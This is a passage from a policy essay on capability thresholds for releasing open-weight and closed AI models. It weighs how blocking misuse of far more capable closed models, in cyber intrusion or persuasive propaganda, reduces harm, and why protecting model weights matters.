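Such a threshold need not affect most open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the ten most downloaded ones differ widely in capability, and it favours safety assurances only for powerful releases. A developer has most reason to stop and test before releasing the first downloadable model that can complete long intrusions, because that release would change *e* a lot, while a model that trails several others already available would change it very little.

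Thresholds also matter for closed models that are far more capable than any open-weight model, because a blocked operator has no good substitute. If *e* were 0.1, with *r* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.8, a block would prevent 82 percent of the harm. The developer must also protect the weights, since a thief who published them would immediately end the model's lead. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking accordingly requires stronger security as well as safeguards against misuse.

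A threshold could be useful even against propaganda if closed models were far enough ahead of open ones. Fortune describes research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. The quality of the model may matter much more for changing someone's mind in conversation than for filling a fake newspaper. If a closed model became far more persuasive than any open one, *e* would be lower for campaigns that relied on such conversations, and blocking those campaigns would prevent much more harm than blocking CopyCop's articles does today.
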